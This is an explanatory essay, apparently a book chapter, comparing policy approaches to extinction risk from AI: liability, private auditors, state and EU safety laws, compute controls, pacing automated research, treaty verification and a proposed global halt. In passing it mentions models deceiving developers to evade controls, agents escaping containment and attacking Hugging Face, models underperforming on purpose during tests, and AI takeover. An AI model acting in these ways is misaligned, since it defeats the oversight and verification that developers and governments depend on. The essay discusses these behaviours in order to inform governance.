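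Insurance works badly for extinction risk because an insurer prices only the claims it expects to pay. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion cyberattack, the premium must include at least $50 million for it. A 1% chance of killing everyone adds nothing to the premium, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil tries to get round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller accident reveals that a developer was also risking a disaster too large to compensate, he would let the court add punitive damages for the larger risk. In a simple version, suppose a system has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster with a loss of $L$, and a probability $q$ of causing a revealing accident that leaves a court standing. The extra damages should then be

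$$\frac{pL}{q}$$

If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, extinction is a loss of $80 quadrillion. With $q$ at 10% and $p$ at one in 100 million, the extra damages are $8 billion, which a large developer could pay. With $p$ at one in 10,000, they are $80 trillion, which no company or insurer could pay. So the scheme would deter developers from taking tiny risks of extinction but would be much less effective against large ones. It also fails if the first serious accident causes extinction.

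### Private auditors who compete

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark suggest that governments rely on private regulators for the expertise they lack. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would be regulated.) The government sets a public goal, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and licenses private regulators that have a credible method of reaching it. Every developer must hire one but can choose which, so the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails.

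This would make it easier to replace outdated tests like the one that wasted Alice's time in the earlier story. The danger is that regulators will compete to be lenient. Suppose a lenient report keeps a client worth $5 million, but a regulator caught being lenient loses a licence worth $50 million in future profits. Leniency is profitable unless the government has more than a 10% chance of catching the regulator.

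Paolo Bova and colleagues modelled such a market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) and found that paying regulators only when they catch an offender works badly. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. A target accident rate is useless for an accident that can happen only once. To reduce the chance that neither humans nor machines survive, the government would need goals it can measure beforehand, such as how often test agents escape containment.

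Dean Ball's version, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is voluntary. A developer that meets a licensed private body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over what customers do with its models. This protection gives developers a good reason to join, but it weakens the liability that Sacks relies on to keep them careful.

California considered a similar bargain. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early draft that might have protected the developers of certified models in civil cases. The law that the governor approved on 9 September 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, omits this protection. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire these auditors, who may charge market rates but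 may not accept a fee that depends on the result. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. The legislative digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that the final version is significantly weaker in one respect. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit.

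Two California laws together determine who may audit AI developers, but they don't require developers to hire an auditor or meet a set goal. The laws barely delay AI development, and they won't do much to prevent extinction until another law, or fear of the courts, gives developers a reason to buy audits.

### Disclosure and audits required by law

Illinois is the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three states use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

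The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ operations. From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it has. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the company. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

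A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. These categories include an engineered disease and an AI takeover, two of the main routes to human extinction. The company must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries are valuable because a developer automating its own research would probably use its best models for that before selling them.

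The audit checks only whether the company has followed the Act and its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. A company can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Had this law applied, Anthropic could still have dropped its pause pledge in much the same way. But while a promise remains in the plan, the state can fine the company for breaking it.

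The reporting rule also has a gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm, such as a death or injury from loss of control. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Illinois's law might not have required it either, since nobody was hurt and lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

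The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version relies mainly on published plans and incident reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Officials can therefore update some outdated requirements without waiting for legislators.

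The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, then test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

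| | Illinois | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dates | In force January 2027; plans and audits from January 2028 | In force January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Outside scrutiny | Yearly audit | No compulsory audit | The Commission can test a model |
| Largest fine | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

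For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the European fine could reach $600 million, while the fine for a first violation in Illinois would be at most $1 million. But the European Act mostly does not apply to research until a developer puts a model on the market. It might not cover a model that an American company used only to build the next one, so the Illinois reports on internal use are a useful addition.

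None of these laws makes a developer wait for permission before releasing a model, so the argument about deaths from delay has little force against them. The Illinois law also lets a company comply through a federal law instead, if the federal reporting and audit requirements are at least as strict. This answers part of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The serious weakness of disclosure is that officials in the American states may learn of a danger that these laws give them no power to stop.

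### Speeding up protection first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up protective and decentralising technologies first. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. Vaccines and secure software make people safer without putting a ruler in charge of them, so the proposal appeals to accelerationists who fear concentrated power.

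It could also help protection keep up with technology, which matters much in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published the report by Fist and colleagues, suggests using AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software before attackers use them, or to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into a language that rules out whole classes of error. It also suggests that the government could spend $80 million a year looking for new diseases in waste water and in samples from travellers. The government could also stockpile respirators and test lamps and vapours that clean indoor air.

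Computers are easier to defend than human bodies. A programmer can copy a software patch to millions of machines almost for free, but a government has to make and deliver respirators and vaccines. The institute thinks AI will help biological attackers more than defenders, because attackers mainly lack knowledge, while defenders are mainly limited by how much they can produce.

Good equipment for a small share of the population might be enough to prevent extinction, since Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could revive the species. But if Cotra is right that the machines depend on tens of millions of people, a successionist should want broader protection for as long as that dependence lasts. Better masks would do little against a superintelligence that invented new ways to attack, and they wouldn't make machine successors any more worth having.

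In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin first recommends liability. If that seems insufficient, he suggests being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. One way would be to build a control into every new industrial AI chip so that it keeps running only if three international bodies each sign a fresh authorisation every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so no government could switch off its rivals' machines and keep its own running.

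The design is clever, but it makes stopping much easier than continuing. Since all three must sign, any one of them could shut down the world's industrial AI by refusing, or threaten to. It also wouldn't control chips already sold, which may last five to seven years, so governments would have to adopt it long before they needed it. If hospitals and power grids came to rely on AI, a sudden shutdown could kill people.

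A cut in computing power also loses its effect over time. The institute estimates that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold each year. At that rate, a year of better methods would cancel a 90% cut, and two years would cancel a 99% cut. The cut would probably also slow these improvements, because researchers need chips for their experiments, so the pause might last somewhat longer.

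### Preparing to pace automated research

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI can't yet develop its own successor without human help and may never be able to. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter asking the American government to help develop the means to pace automated AI research. The letter didn't specify what pacing would involve, and the Institute for Progress offers the most detailed answer.

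In its version, experts would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set a measurable threshold for each. The government would act only when a developer crossed a threshold, by giving that developer incentives to move chips and staff from the dangerous research to serving customers, making models safer or protecting society.

An example with invented numbers shows why this might appeal to an accelerationist. Suppose a company uses 40% of its chips to serve customers, 30% for automated AI research and 30% for other work. If it cut automated research to 10% and used the freed chips to serve customers, they would have 50% more computing power. The company's next model would arrive later, but people would get more use from the current one. In a summary for the blog Noahpinion, Fist and Khan add that AI might still improve faster than it does today.

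The institute does not think a slowdown is justified yet. Its 23 recommendations are meant to be worth adopting even if the danger turns out to be small. One is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year, or about 25 cents per American. CAISI would place staff inside the companies and draft both the thresholds and the rules for how closely people must supervise automated research.

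Modest preparation of this kind largely meets Naam's objection. The evidence on acceleration is still mixed. A simple forecast from METR is that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration in its own measurements as of August 2026. The developers can't easily call the concern eccentric, since their own safety policies list it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) documents this for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

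The institute also wants Congress to make developers publish the documents that set out the values and principles they try to train into their models. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this voluntarily. The requirement matters particularly to successionists because it would let outsiders see what sort of successor a company was trying to make, although a published document doesn't prove that the model has those values.

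A reader of Fist and Khan's post noticed a tension in the plan, which also aims to extend the American lead over China. The institute estimates this lead at about eight months and thinks it could exceed two years, in the best case, with tighter chip controls and measures to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. The extra time would let American companies move resources to safety without falling behind. But none of the recommendations would require this, and a company could use all the extra time for more automated research.

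AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic limits and extending them abroad later. One reason, which Hyams also gives, is that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy. That effect is probably real but limited. According to an American industry estimate cited by the institute, stopping such copying would add about seven months to the American lead, so a domestic slowdown lasting years would eventually need Chinese cooperation.

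### What inspectors could check

Arms control had the advantage that missiles are large and can be counted. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. Satellites could watch missile silos and submarine bases, and each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, so a government that wanted to cheat had to build weapons and hide them.

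A limit on self-improvement would cap how fast an AI's abilities could grow. To enforce it, inspectors would have to measure those abilities on two dates, using a unit both countries accepted, and make sure nobody was hiding a better model. A model that could recognise the test might also perform badly on purpose. The research itself could be hard to detect, because an improvement may come from an idea that fits on one page and can be tested on the same chips that answer customers' questions.

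The obvious substitute is to limit computing power, which inspectors can observe more easily. The institute describes four ways to check how a data centre uses its chips. Meters could record the electricity supply, and inspectors could infer the type of work from its pattern. Secure components inside the chips could confirm certain facts about their use. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the calculations. Or an AI that both sides trusted could examine secret records, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

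Sampling can be surprisingly powerful. If 1% of the jobs in a data centre broke the rules and inspectors reran 300 at random, the chance of including at least one would be

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

But this works only for jobs the operator has declared, in a building the inspectors know about. A matching result also shows only that the chips did the stated calculation, and the purpose of that calculation may still be unclear.

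| What an agreement might limit | How inspectors could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite pictures, heat and records of chip sales | Hidden sites and chips rented in other countries |
| The size of training runs | Power meters, secure chips and sampled calculations | Better methods that need fewer chips |
| The share of chips used for automated research | Classifying the work, or a trusted AI inspector | Research disguised as ordinary use |
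| The speed of self-improvement | Repeated tests, with evaluators inside the company | Hidden models, deliberate failures and unpublished ideas |

None of the four technical methods is mature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them. The institute wants government and industry to run contests in which teams sign mock agreements, operate small clusters of chips, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. It warns that an agreement made today would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, so without better technology "pacing" could in practice mean pausing.

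In August the institute recommended that the United States and China use their planned talks to draft joint guidelines on automated research and discuss which verification methods they would accept. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced something more modest, a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could be very useful if one country's escaped agents attacked the other and the attack looked deliberate. But the announcement put no limit on how fast either country develops AI.

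### How the six proposals compare

| Proposal | Danger it best addresses | Delay to useful work | Objection it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and insurance | Accidents and misuse that leave survivors | Little | Officials don't know which precautions to require | Nobody can collect after extinction |
| Competing private auditors | Poor containment and dangerous abilities | Little, if audits are quick | Public agencies are slow and lack expertise | Auditors may compete to be lenient |
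| Disclosure and compulsory audits | Hidden risks, including those from internal models | Very little | Rules cost lives and crush start-ups | American states can learn of a danger without being able to stop it |
| Defensive accelerationism | Engineered disease and hacking | None for protective work; severe during a computing cut | Regulation concentrates power | Biological defences take time to build |
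| Preparing to pace | Runaway automated research and worthless successors | None until a developer crosses a threshold | An explosion may never happen | Nobody has agreed on the thresholds |
| International agreement | A race between states | Depends on the limit | China will keep going | Verification is immature |

The proposals also depend on each other. Pacing thresholds are useless if the government can't find out what developers do internally, and disclosure laws are meant to provide that information. Auditors have a stronger reason to be thorough if a court can later hold them or their clients liable. Only pacing and an international agreement could do much to prevent worthless succession, because they could give researchers time to study what the machines are like.

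### The call for a binding halt

Some people think all six are inadequate. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose what goals emerge. They think a superintelligence with almost any accidental goal would use the Earth for its own purposes and kill everyone on it. Since no one would get a second attempt, they want a worldwide ban on building one. The ban would put anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024 under international monitoring and forbid the publication of research on more efficient AI. Governments would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre.

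Yudkowsky and Soares make a serious case against milder rules. A threshold helps only if developers can recognise the dangerous step before they take it, and nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence. Auditors might describe the problem accurately without solving it. Pacing gives researchers more time, but everyone still dies if they don't solve the problem in that time. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the surviving machines to pursue goals that nobody would value, so most successionists ought to share their fear if their premises are right.

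How long a wait is justified depends heavily on how likely disaster is. In Bostrom's model, even an initial risk of 80% justifies waiting only about 5 to 14 years. That supports a long but temporary halt, which is compatible with what many advocates ask for. But the condition for ending it matters, because a ban that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe could last forever, while the risk of extinction from other causes builds up.

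The ban would also be hard to enforce. If methods kept improving tenfold each year, eight chips would do the work of 8,000 within three years. The ban therefore has to cover ideas as well as hardware, and a government that polices ideas needs the surveillance that Verdon fears. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could also start one of the wars that the ban is supposed to prevent.

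A halt would be easier to verify than pacing. Inspectors would only need to find large collections of chips and confirm that they were switched off or doing permitted work, rather than measure how fast an AI is improving. If a frightening accident persuaded the United States and China to act before anyone had developed better verification, a crude halt might be the only agreement they could enforce. Accelerationists who want to avoid a halt therefore have good reason to pay for verification research now.
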